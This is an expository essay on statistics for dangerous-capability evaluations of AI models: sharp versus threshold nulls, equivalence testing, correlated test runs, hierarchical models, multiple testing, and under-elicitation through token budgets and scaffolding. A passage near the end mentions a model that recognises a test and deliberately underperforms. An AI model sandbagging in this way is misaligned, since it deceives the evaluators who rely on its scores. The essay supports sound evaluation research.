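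In the late 1970s, experimenters at Stanford scattered about 10^10 electrons off nuclei and measured a left-right asymmetry of about one part in 10,000. The asymmetry confirmed a theory that required the Z boson, a heavy particle that nobody produced directly until 1982. In a policy trial, an effect of one part in 10,000 would usually be too small to act on.

### Nulls that nobody believes

Physicists sometimes test a null hypothesis they are fairly sure is false. When the Standard Model predicts a process that nobody has yet seen, the null is the Standard Model without that process. Cousins calls this an artificial null.

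One example is the production of single top quarks. Physicists at Fermilab had already observed top quarks in pairs, and they understood the weak force that should produce them singly, so hardly anyone believed that the rate was zero. The experimenters eventually rejected zero at more than five standard errors, but they were interested in the measured rate, because a surprising value could have revealed new physics.

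A current example is *Evidence for the decay B⁰→μ⁺μ⁻ and improved measurements of the decay B⁰ₛ→μ⁺μ⁻* (2026), by the LHCb collaboration, which runs one of the LHC's detectors. The Standard Model predicts that about one B⁰ particle in 10^10 decays into two muons. LHCb reported the first evidence for this decay from a single experiment, at a rate consistent with the prediction. An earlier joint analysis had also claimed evidence, but later work failed to confirm it. Even a Bayes factor that favoured a rate of zero would persuade few physicists here, because they considered that rate so unlikely to start with.

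The Higgs boson, the last Standard Model particle to be discovered, in 2012, falls in between. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that most particle physicists would have bet on it well before there was direct evidence. But Cousins thinks "no Higgs" deserved some belief, because unknown physics could have replaced the particle or hidden it from the searches.

Physicists also lose their sharp null when they can't calculate precisely what the Standard Model predicts. In *Measurement of the local and nonlocal amplitudes in B⁺→K⁺μ⁺μ⁻ decays* (2026), LHCb compared another rare decay with theory. The disagreement ranged from 1.6 to 4 standard errors, depending on which calculation of the particles' internal structure the physicists used.

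### Where five sigma came from

Physicists call a standard error a sigma, and by convention they claim a discovery at five sigma, where the p-value is about 1 in 3.5 million. The convention goes back to the 1960s, when physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms.

Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. He estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce more than a hundred three-sigma bumps and about three four-sigma bumps a year, but a five-sigma bump only about once every 35 years. His colleague Luis Alvarez described a computer program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no particle in them. The first person to try it picked out two of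 the simulations as significant and dismissed his own data.

Physicists can now calculate part of this correction. ATLAS, one of the two LHC teams that found the Higgs boson, reported 5.9 sigma at the particle's mass and 5.1 sigma after allowing for the other masses where a bump could have appeared.

The other reason for such a high threshold is error in the instruments and in the models of them. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, considers a result dominated by such errors. If the experimenters have underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and the true p-value is about 20,000 times larger than the published one. His *Five sigma revisited* (2023) describes an LHCb anomaly that largely disappeared once the team found a source of background it had overlooked.

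Neither reason has anything to do with the paradox, and a fixed cutoff doesn't prevent it. Lyons shows the problem with a simple count. The null predicts one event, the rival theory predicts ten, and the experimenters see ten, which is a five-sigma excess and strong evidence for the rival. They then run for ten times as long, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and they see 31. That is again about five sigma above the null, but the data now favour the null by more than 100 million to one. (Both theories here predict a single value, so this isn't the full paradox, but it has the same dependence on the amount of data.)

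Cousins calls the idea of an automatic five-sigma rule a myth. In his view, experienced physicists informally weigh the p-value against the size of the effect, their prior belief and the consequences of being wrong. Lyons speaks of a "subconscious Bayes factor" and once proposed replacing the single cutoff with a graded scale: three sigma for single top quarks, five for the Higgs boson, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

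The evidence for this is mostly testimony from insiders, but it fits how physicists treat surprising results. In 2022 a Fermilab team published a mass for the W boson, a carrier of the weak force, that was seven sigma from the prediction. Lyons still wanted independent confirmation, and a later measurement disagreed with Fermilab's. The five-sigma rule still has some force. Lyons reports that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything less, and Cousins concedes that some of his colleagues apply the threshold without much thought.

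### The statisticians' doubts

Many statisticians, whose remarks Cousins collects, doubt that anyone ever believes a sharp null. Ward Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that, in typical applications, everyone involved knows from the start that the null is false. Stephen Vardeman held that competent scientists treat their own theories as convenient fictions. Joseph Kadane had found only one null he could seriously believe in about 15 years of looking, in a test of an astrologer. George Casella and Roger Berger objected to the usual fifty-fifty prior, arguing that nobody runs experiments they expect to fail half the time.

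Cousins replies that these statisticians have evidently not spent much time with particle physicists. He gave the kaon search a 1% chance of finding a new force, but it was still worth doing because that would have been a major discovery. He accepts that all models are wrong when the model is a simulation of a detector, which is at best a good approximation. But physicists calibrate the detector to test a law of nature, and he thinks it reasonable to believe that the law is exact. The physicist Philip Anderson took the same view of a claimed fifth force, arguing that the hypothesis that no such force exists should start with a probability of something like one half.

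Cousins can also answer that the three-scale condition doesn't require the null to be exactly true, only to be much narrower than the measurement uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues themselves made a similar point when they described a null hypothesis as a small, hazily defined region.

The economist Edward Leamer called it "a peculiar and unlikely blend of knowledge and ignorance" to put special belief in one value of a parameter while knowing almost nothing about the alternatives. Cousins replies that this blend is common in particle physics, where physicists have a well-tested theory but know little about what lies beyond it. His reply succeeds for particle physics but doesn't carry over to other fields, and he doesn't claim that it does. He suggests that statisticians elsewhere distrust sharp nulls because their models contain no fundamental laws, so doubt about the model outweighs any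 question about the exact value of a parameter.

No law of nature fixes a language model's score at what it would get by guessing. To tell whether a capability test resembles the kaon search, a developer needs to know how wide a range of capability counts as "safe", how wide a range is plausible if the model isn't safe, and how small the measurement error is, including any error that more test runs would not remove.

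## What "safe" can mean as a hypothesis

The range of capability that counts as "safe" depends on what the developer claims. The strictest claim is that the model never succeeds at a dangerous task. A developer could also claim that the model succeeds no more often than lucky guesses or grading errors would produce, that it gives people no help with such a task, or that its capability lies below a danger level. A significance test and Bayes's theorem can conflict badly over some of these claims and hardly at all over others.

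### A success rate of exactly zero

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't break into a certain test network, meaning that its success rate is exactly zero. If the model breaks in once, the claim is false. That result is impossible under the null hypothesis, so the p-value is zero and the Bayes factor for safe is also zero, whatever the prior, which means the two methods can't disagree.

The p-value and the Bayes factor don't disagree after a run of failures either, although the Bayes factor can then look more impressive than it is. If the model fails 300 times in a row, the p-value is 1. With a prior spread evenly over all success rates from 0 to 100%, the Bayes factor for safe is 301. Most of that comes from ruling out high success rates, which a few dozen failures would have ruled out. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still fail 300 times in a row 74% of the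 time, so the Bayes factor for safe against that rate alone is only 1.35. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts would expect about ten successes from such a model.

The success also has to be genuine. If an automated grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in a thousand, a model with no capability will appear to succeed about ten times in 10,000 attempts. The developer should then test against a rate of 0.1% rather than zero. The proton-decay searches have the same problem, because a single candidate event doesn't establish decay when the expected background could have produced it.

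### A rate equal to a known background

Capability testing most resembles particle physics when the null hypothesis is a success rate fixed by guessing or by grader error. The tester knows this single value in advance, some models may really have that rate, and a long automated test can measure tiny departures from it. The paradox therefore still occurs, as it did with the score of 25,342 out of 100,000.

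Neither the p-value of 0.006 nor the 91% posterior for "exactly 25%" says how much the model knows. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4 = 25% + 75% × k

A score of 25.342% gives a k of about 0.5%, meaning the model knows the answers to about 456 questions in 100,000. The 95% interval, from a method that captures the true value in 95% of tests, runs from about 0.1% to 0.8%. The tester who rejects "exactly 25%" and the tester who is 91% sure of it can both accept that the model knows less than 1% of the answers. The model would have to know 73% of the answers to score 80%, the danger level in the earlier two-option example.

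This estimate is far more useful for a sign-off than the p-value or the posterior for the sharp null. It is still an average, though, so the developer would have to look at scores by topic to find out where the 456 answers fall. They are probably trivia if they are scattered across the subject, but the model could be a real help if they all concern the one laboratory step where novices usually fail.

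A recent test of a capability that isn't dangerous in itself had a similar result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can detect when someone has altered their internal computation. Each altered run had a matching sham run with no alteration, and the score was the share of pairs in which the model's report pointed to the altered run, counting ties as half. A model that always answers "something changed" ties on every pair and scores exactly 50%, so the design fixes the null hypothesis at that value.

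Over 11,216 pairs, the models scored 50.07%. The published interval excludes chance and puts the score about 3.4 standard errors above it, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.0003. Ferrara didn't calculate a Bayes factor, but a prior spread evenly from 50% to 100% gives one of about 3 in favour of exact chance, which makes this real test of language models a mild case of the paradox.

Ferrara didn't treat the result as evidence of introspection, because an advantage of less than one extra pair in a thousand is useless for monitoring. The result was also fragile, since counting unreadable answers as "no evidence" instead of dropping those pairs moved the estimate by 32 times its own size and reversed its sign.

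In real tests of dangerous knowledge, the guessing rate may also be the wrong baseline. WMDP-Bio is a widely used set of four-option questions on hazardous biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of its questions. A program with no knowledge of biology could score about 12 standard deviations above guessing on 1,000 such questions by always picking the longest option.

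*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio when they saw the answer options without the questions. It introduces an 868-question version that leaves out questions that can be answered this way. A tester who uses the original set and rejects the hypothesis that a model scores exactly 25%, as expected from random guessing, may have detected only an ability to pick out answers from the options. The null hypothesis should be the score of a model without the relevant knowledge, which has to be measured and has its own error.

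### No uplift at all

In an uplift trial, the usual null hypothesis is that access to the model makes no difference. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to isolate the effect of access. Both groups worked without human guidance and could read online forums but not post questions. The group with language models used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. If the models gave no uplift, the two groups would have exactly the same chance of completing the tasks.

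The hypothesis that uplift is exactly zero is as precise as the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but there is much less reason to believe it. Arithmetic gives the expected score of a model that guesses, but it can't give a model's effect on a person in a laboratory. The model may save one participant a week and lead another to try an approach that fails. For the uplift to be exactly zero, these effects would have to cancel out. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* quotes the statistician John Tukey as saying of such comparisons that the effects of two treatments are "(almost) always different for some decimal place".

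Statisticians disagree about such nulls. Cousins recounts a 1995 exchange in which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin wrote that realistic priors in social science put no lump of probability at zero. Adrian Raftery disagreed, arguing that social scientists are prepared to act as if their priors had such a lump and often consider it possible that an effect is small. But "small" describes a range, so his argument better supports a null that covers a narrow range around zero than a null of exactly zero.

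A trial can't establish zero uplift. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero between two groups without measuring the entire population.

For now, the paradox is a minor worry in these trials because they are so small. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, and the standard error of the difference in completion rates was about 4 percentage points. If a tester thinks that any uplift could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points, a result just significant at the 5% level would favour "no uplift" only in a trial of roughly 700 people or more. Low power is a much bigger problem at the size of this trial.

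### Capability below a threshold

A test of the below-threshold hypothesis checks only which side of a limit the model is on. Guth and Namjoo (2023), in *Bayesian questions with frequentist answers*, call this threshold testing and give the example of lead in drinking water. A water company needs to know whether the concentration exceeds the safety limit, not whether it is exactly zero or what its exact value is.

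For such questions, the p-value can equal the posterior probability that the rate is below the threshold. Suppose a test result lies 2.5 standard errors above the threshold, and the tester uses a flat prior, which means treating all nearby rates as equally plausible. The posterior distribution is then a bell curve centred on the result, with 0.6% of its area below the threshold. To get the p-value, the tester centres the same curve on the threshold and takes the area above the result, which is also 0.6% because the distance is the same.

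Casella and Berger (1987) proved a more general version in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*. It assumes that the errors have a bell-shaped or similar distribution and that the result falls on the far side of the threshold. If the prior is symmetric about the threshold and has a single peak there, the posterior probability of the null is at least as large as the p-value, and it approaches the p-value as the prior widens.

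With a sharp null, the p-value and the posterior can't agree in this way. If half the prior sits on one exact value and the result has a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the posterior for that value can't fall below 0.21, however the tester spreads the other half. In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987; a different Berger) concluded from results like this that p-values and evidence are irreconcilable. Their analysis also covers nulls that span a very narrow range.

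Casella and Berger attribute the conflict between the test and the evidence to the lump in the prior, meaning the probability concentrated on a single value. Suppose a tester gives "safe" a prior probability of one half and must decide how to distribute it over the rates at or below the threshold. If the result is above the threshold, "safe" comes out most probable when the whole half is placed exactly at the threshold, because that is the safe rate closest to the result. Casella and Berger therefore doubt that any prior with such a lump is impartial. Physicists would answer that they don't want an impartial prior when they have a well-tested law. A developer has no law that puts a model's rate exactly at the danger threshold, so the criticism seems right for thresholds.

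Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, take the agreement between p-values and posterior probabilities in one-sided tests as a reason to keep using p-values. That is reasonable as long as the prior is roughly flat across the threshold. A longer test helps because it reduces measurement uncertainty, and a smooth prior is closer to flat over the narrower range of values that remain plausible. More data at the same p-value therefore brings the two methods together when the hypothesis is a threshold and the prior is smooth, whereas it drives them apart when the null is sharp.

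### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A tester who finds no significant sign of danger hasn't yet shown that the model is safe. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point, "detection is not certification", about smaller copies of language models that are meant to perform like the originals.

Equivalence testing is the standard way to support a claim of "no meaningful effect". *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. The tester first chooses the smallest effect that would matter and uses it to set an upper and a lower bound. The tester then tries to reject effects at or above the upper bound with one test, and effects at or below the lower bound with the other. If both tests reject, the tester may conclude that any effect is too small to matter. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence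 interval lies entirely between the bounds.

Suppose the smallest departure from guessing that matters on the four-option test is one percentage point. A score of 25.342% is 4.7 standard errors below 26% and nearly 10 above 24%, so it easily passes the equivalence test, even though the ordinary test rejects the hypothesis that the model is exactly guessing. Only the upper bound matters for safety, because a model that does worse than guessing isn't a concern. The null hypothesis for that bound is that the model scores at least one point above guessing, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the model is safe.

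Ferrara looked for the tightest bound the data could support, rather than choosing one in advance. At the 5% level, the models' advantage over chance was below 0.11 percentage points, which is much more informative than "significantly different from 50%".

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) distinguishes evidence for an exact value from evidence for a negligible effect. Suppose a model answers 5 of 20 four-option questions correctly, which is the average score from guessing. With the prior from the four-option test, the Bayes factor for "exactly 25%" is 5.6. But the data are also compatible with a true rate as high as about 45%, which would mean that the model knows more than a quarter of the answers. A sign-off committee that saw only the Bayes factor could easily think that the test had ruled out that much knowledge.

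The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Patra and Jha imagine a school district that tests a reading app on 100 pupils and compares them with 100 others. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't be worth the cost. The trial gives a p-value of 0.034, and the Bayes factor also favours an effect, by about 2 to 1. Yet the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the district still doesn't know whether the app is worth buying. An uplift trial could likewise reject "no uplift" and leave a developer unsure whether the uplift is large enough to matter.

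Lovric argues that replacing the sharp null with a range is the only genuine way to resolve the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. On a long enough test, a score that is only just significant against 25% is well inside any range of negligible departures. The Bayes factor and the equivalence test then both strongly favour the range. The Bayesian calculation behaves much as before, and the conflict disappears because the significance tester no longer tests whether the rate is exactly 25%.

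Lovric also argues that experts can discuss the edge of the range because it is the smallest effect of practical importance, whereas the prior width is often little more than a guess. This is a strong argument for capability tests, which need a danger level anyway. However, the range must be wide compared with the measurement uncertainty, or it behaves like a single point and the three-scale condition applies again. Lovric's argument also concerns results that end up well inside the range, while sign-off is harder for results near its edge.

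### A conflict that remains at the threshold

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds in more than 5% of a set of simulated attacks. A tester is 99% sure that the model's success rate is below this threshold, and spreads that 99% evenly over rates from 0 to 5% and the remaining 1% evenly over rates from 5% to 100%. The model then succeeds in 5,172 of 100,000 attempts, which is 2.5 standard errors above the threshold. The p-value for the hypothesis that the model is safe is about 0.006, but the posterior probability that it is safe is about 0.92.

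The calculation follows from a formula in Casella and Berger's paper for priors that jump at the threshold:

posterior odds for safe = (prior density just below ÷ prior density just above) × p/(1 − p)

The prior density (the prior probability per percentage point) is 99%/5 below the threshold and 1%/95 above it, a ratio of 1,881. Multiplying this ratio by 0.0062/0.9938 gives odds of about 11.8 to 1 in favour of a value below the threshold, or a probability of 0.92.

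"Safe" is still favoured here because its prior odds were 99 to 1. The test result counts against it by more than 8 to 1, since the Bayes factor for "safe" is 0.12. This is a base-rate effect, like the fifteen heads from a drawer in which only one coin in a hundred is a trick coin. It resembles the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, but in that paradox the Bayes factor favours the null.

The conflict doesn't grow with the number of attempts either, because the formula doesn't depend on sample size. With ten million attempts, a success rate of 5.017% would be 2.5 standard errors above the threshold, and the posterior probability of safety would again be 0.92. With a sharp null, the same increase in attempts would have multiplied the Bayes factor for safe by ten.

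The shape of the prior matters as much as the 99%:

| Prior probability below 5% | Shape of the prior | Posterior for safety after 5,172 successes in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | flat from 0 to 100%, no jump | 0.006 |
| 50% | flat on each side, jump at 5% | 0.11 |
| 99% | flat on each side, jump at 5% | 0.92 |
| 99% | smooth decline from 0, no jump | 0.007 |

The smooth prior in the table falls off exponentially, so low success rates are the most plausible, and 99% of its probability still lies below 5%. A tester with this prior was just as sure beforehand that the model was safe, but ends up more than 99% sure that it is over the threshold. This tester considered rates of 4.99% and 5.01% almost equally plausible, so the choice between them depends on the data. Under the prior with the jump, a rate just below 5% is nearly 1,900 times as plausible as one just above.

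That is hard to defend for a threshold that a committee chose. It could make sense if models came in two kinds, with and without some crucial skill, and the 5% threshold happened to separate them. Otherwise, a tester who writes down "99% safe" and spreads that probability evenly has assumed a strong belief about the threshold itself, probably without meaning to.

All of these testers would agree that the true rate is within about a third of a percentage point of 5%. Whether it matters which side of 5% the rate is on depends on how well justified that exact threshold is.

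### Can a danger level sit on a test's scale?

The obvious objection to the below-threshold hypothesis is that its threshold is vague. The limit for lead in water is a concentration, which is also what tests measure. A danger level for an AI model is more likely to be a phrase such as "significantly help a novice", which doesn't specify 5%, or any other score, on a particular test.

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes how a team at Anthropic considered thresholds that combined levels of hacking, planning and social engineering, but felt unable to defend them after months of work. Some tasks were trivial or impossible depending on the setup. For example, it is easy to mislead a novice who doesn't much care about the answer but hard to mislead an expert, and it wasn't clear which of them a real attack would have to fool.

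The team moved to more realistic tests of sabotage. They gathered statistics from single interactions, simulated a year of use with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards from the simulation to a threshold. Duvenaud thinks this is more defensible but says it still doesn't settle exactly where thresholds should be.

Medicine has found ways to turn a vague phrase into a number. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference because that is the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". The equivalent for AI would be the test score at which a model starts to help people noticeably. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks, yet their trial found no clear uplift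 on the core tasks. This is weak evidence that a good score doesn't translate directly into uplift.

One response is to return to the no-capability hypothesis, which needs no threshold. If a model can't meaningfully beat guessing even after thorough elicitation, it is presumably below every danger level anyone would propose for that test. This was a good argument for weak models, but it doesn't apply once a model beats guessing, as frontier models do on most such tests.

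The vagueness also matters much less for some scores than for others. If experts place the danger level on the four-option test anywhere between 40% and 90%, a score of 25.342% is below all of their thresholds, so the developer can sign off on that test without settling which threshold is right. If a model scores 60%, the outcome depends on which threshold is used.

When a result is close to the threshold, uncertainty about where the threshold should be can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the experts who chose 5% for the simulated attacks admit that the right figure could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. If we treat that percentage point as the threshold's standard error, the result of 5.17% is less than 0.2 standard errors above the threshold, instead of 2.5. With a flat prior, the probability that the model is below the danger level rises from 0.6% to 43%, and running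 another million attempts would barely change it.

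## Errors that more test runs do not remove

A longer test can't determine where to set the danger level, and it may also reduce the uncertainty in the score less than expected. The p-value and the posterior conflict only when the measurement uncertainty is far smaller than the prior width. The four-option test had an uncertainty that small, 0.137 percentage points, only because of two generous assumptions, that its 100,000 answers were independent and that chance was the only source of error.

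### Two hundred attempts at each question

The filtered version of WMDP-Bio has 868 questions, so a tester must ask each one more than 100 times to collect 100,000 answers. Suppose the four-option test has 500 questions, each asked 200 times.

Attempts at the same question tend to have the same result. A model that knows nothing about the subject may still prefer one option nearly every time, perhaps because it is the longest, and so get that question right nearly always or nearly never. The within-question correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if every attempt at a question has the same result. The **design effect** is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of the score:

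design effect = 1 + (attempts per question − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. The 100,000 answers are then worth about 4,800 independent ones, and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of 20.9, rising from 0.137 to 0.63 percentage points. The score of 25.342% is only about 0.5 standard errors above guessing. The p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.29, so the test no longer rejects "safe".

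More attempts at the same questions would barely help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated attempts at one item can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Here that limit is ten per question, or 5,000 in total, and the tester's existing attempts are already worth 4,800. In the paper's results on the VerifyBench benchmark, ten repeated judgements of an item by a language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgements, depending on the model and the prompt.

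Different questions can be near-copies too. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions on average from each rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule is about 0.9, so 45 of them give little more information than one. Treating them as independent made the p-values for comparisons between the top models about three times too small.

Repeated prompts do not always cause this problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) checked a large collection of human votes on chatbot answers, in which people rarely used the same prompt twice, and found that correcting for repeated prompts changed almost nothing. A tester therefore has to estimate from the data how strongly results on the same prompt are correlated.

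The simplest remedy is to average the attempts at each question and calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. *GYROval* (2026) takes this from a 2024 paper by Miller. The method needs a reasonable number of groups (here, questions), because with only 11 to 20, a test at a nominal 5% level gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

It can be hard to say what counts as one trial. Kaur considers an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer. Together, the hundred prompts make up one trial, and a second would mean starting again with a different person or random seed.

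Repeated attempts do measure very precisely how accurate the model is on the exact questions in the benchmark. *New Report* (February 2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. On these 500 questions, the model's score is still about 2.6 standard errors above 25%. But a model with no knowledge could score that high if its habitual preferences happened to favour the right answers to these 500, and a sign-off concerns the subject as a whole.

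### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model represents the groups in the data directly. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a version built at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for capability tests. Attempts belong to questions, questions to topics and topics to broader domains. In simplified form, the model says:

log odds of success = overall ability + topic effect + question effect

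The software estimates all of these together, along with how much topics and questions vary. If questions vary a lot, the estimate of overall ability stays uncertain even after thousands of attempts at each question.

Each question's estimate also uses results from the other questions, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple hierarchical model where success rates average 25% across questions and ρ is 0.1, that average has the same weight as nine earlier attempts at each question. If an AI model gets a question right three times out of three, its estimated success rate on that question is 44% rather than the observed 100%. If it gets the question right 150 times out of 200, the estimate is 73%, close to the observed 75%, because the question's own data now outweigh the average.

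This method is most useful when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since a single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the method's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as estimates from resampling whole groups.

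Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent coin tosses would, especially when the model works as an agent. Their statistical model fitted two benchmarks markedly better once it allowed for this extra variation.

A hierarchical model still depends on its assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the standard errors from such a model match the simpler grouped ones if all questions in a group are equally correlated, and can differ if they aren't. A large difference between the two is therefore a warning that the hierarchical model is wrong.

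### Twenty tests at once

Developers test for many capabilities, and each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, however many runs it includes. If a developer carries out 20 independent tests at this level on a model that has none of the capabilities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The original p-value of 0.006 would fail. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less severe methods:

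- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Like Bonferroni's, it keeps the chance of *any* false alarm below 5%.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on, and rejects every null up to the last one that passes. It limits the expected *share* of false alarms among the rejections to 5%.

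Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006 and 0.0095, and the other 16 are above 0.05. Bonferroni rejects one null hypothesis, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report.

When the null hypothesis is "safe", these corrections reduce false alarms but also make the tests miss more real capabilities. If a model's true score is three standard errors above guessing, a one-sided test detects the difference 91% of the time at the 5% level, but only 58% of the time at Bonferroni's 0.25% level.

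Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical Bayesian analysis needs no such correction, because it estimates every effect in one model and pulls isolated extreme results towards the average. This works well if the capabilities are similar, but if a model has one dangerous skill among nineteen harmless ones, the analysis will lower the estimate for the dangerous skill, which is the one that matters most.

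### Choices that every run shares

No analysis can estimate the effect of something that never varied across the test runs. For example, if every run used the same prompt wording, the tester can't tell how much the score depends on that wording.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, breaks the error into parts. Leaving out the interactions between them, the formula for N questions, V prompt wordings and R attempts at each combination is:

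variance of the score = question variance/N + wording variance/V + remaining variance/(N × V × R)

With only one wording (V = 1), the middle term stays the same however large N and R become. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard error cannot fall below one point, which is seven times the figure assumed for the four-option test. Five wordings would reduce this part of the error to about 0.45 points.

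The choice of grader also affects every test run. Messing had three language models judge 141 chatbot answers for safety. The graders' disagreements about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variation in the results, and prompt wording for less than 5%. Conventional 95% intervals, which ignored these choices, contained the true value only 80% of the time. Using more graders would help, but averaging their verdicts would not remove a bias they all share.

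Trying several setups and reporting the best score adds another error. If the standard deviation between setups is one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points too high, more than four times the 0.342-point excess in the four-option example. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to choose the setup on one set of questions and report results on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total.

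### Capability that the test fails to draw out

Testers have good reason to look for the best setup, because attackers will. If the testers don't find it, every run understates the model's capability, and averaging more runs makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

Tests can understate a model's capability, partly because they limit its inference budget, the amount of text it may process in an attempt, measured in tokens (roughly, word fragments). UK AISI built a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may only mean that the budget ran out.

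*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two such simulations. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no observed plateau. In another AISI study, reported by The Decoder, models solved about 8% of hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens.

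A larger budget doesn't always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports an international testing exercise in which a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's success on a set of hacking tasks. The effect depends on the model and the task, so a tester can't correct every score by a standard amount.

Test results also depend on the tools and instructions a model is given. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on simulated office work. Without scaffolding to explain the tools, between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps. With full scaffolding, the top five models succeeded on 53% to 63% of tasks, and the choice of scaffolding affected success far more than the choice among those five models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varied the compute budget but used only one simple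 scaffold, and describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, might reveal even more, but outside evaluators often can't try it. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), they can often only send prompts and read the answers, and they have days rather than weeks to do it. Both limits make it easier to miss a dangerous capability. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform, which would bias the result in the same direction.

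Some errors overstate a model's capability, such as when it finds the answers online and scores well without having the skill. Testers can catch that by reading the transcripts, but a transcript of a failed attempt rarely shows what a better setup would have achieved.

Physicists have a comparable problem, since every detector misses some of the particles that pass through it. They can measure how many it misses by sending in particles of known type and energy, correct for the loss, and include the correction's error in the total uncertainty. The closest equivalent for AI is what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. The tester runs the same procedure on it and records how often the capability shows up. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Without it, nobody can judge how strongly a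 failure to find the capability suggests that it is absent.

This bias can easily decide the result of a threshold test. Suppose a model succeeds in 4% of 100,000 simulated attacks and the danger level is 5%. If chance is the only source of error, the score is 16 standard errors below the danger level. But suppose the tester also expects attackers with better tools to raise the success rate by one percentage point on average, with larger gains less likely (an exponential distribution). The probability that the model is below the danger level when those attackers use it is then only 63%, and a million more runs would not change that.

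### From the test to the real attack

Even with perfect elicitation, a test score is only a proxy for the real danger. As Barnett and Thiergart note, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from that set.

Kaur shows mathematically that if a harmful behaviour occurs only on requests that the test almost never includes, any number of test runs can come back clean while most real requests trigger the behaviour. Without an assumption linking test requests to real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in use. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. One measure of shared vocabulary was 0.18 among the test prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those users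 weren't attackers, and a test for misuse should resemble attacks.

Unlike the error from weak elicitation, the proxy error has no obvious direction. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time when the steps are tested separately. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, it completes the whole attack only 35% of the time, so the separate scores make it look more dangerous than it is. If it can retry each failed step once, it completes the attack 90% of the time. The tester needs evidence about how real attacks work to know which calculation applies.

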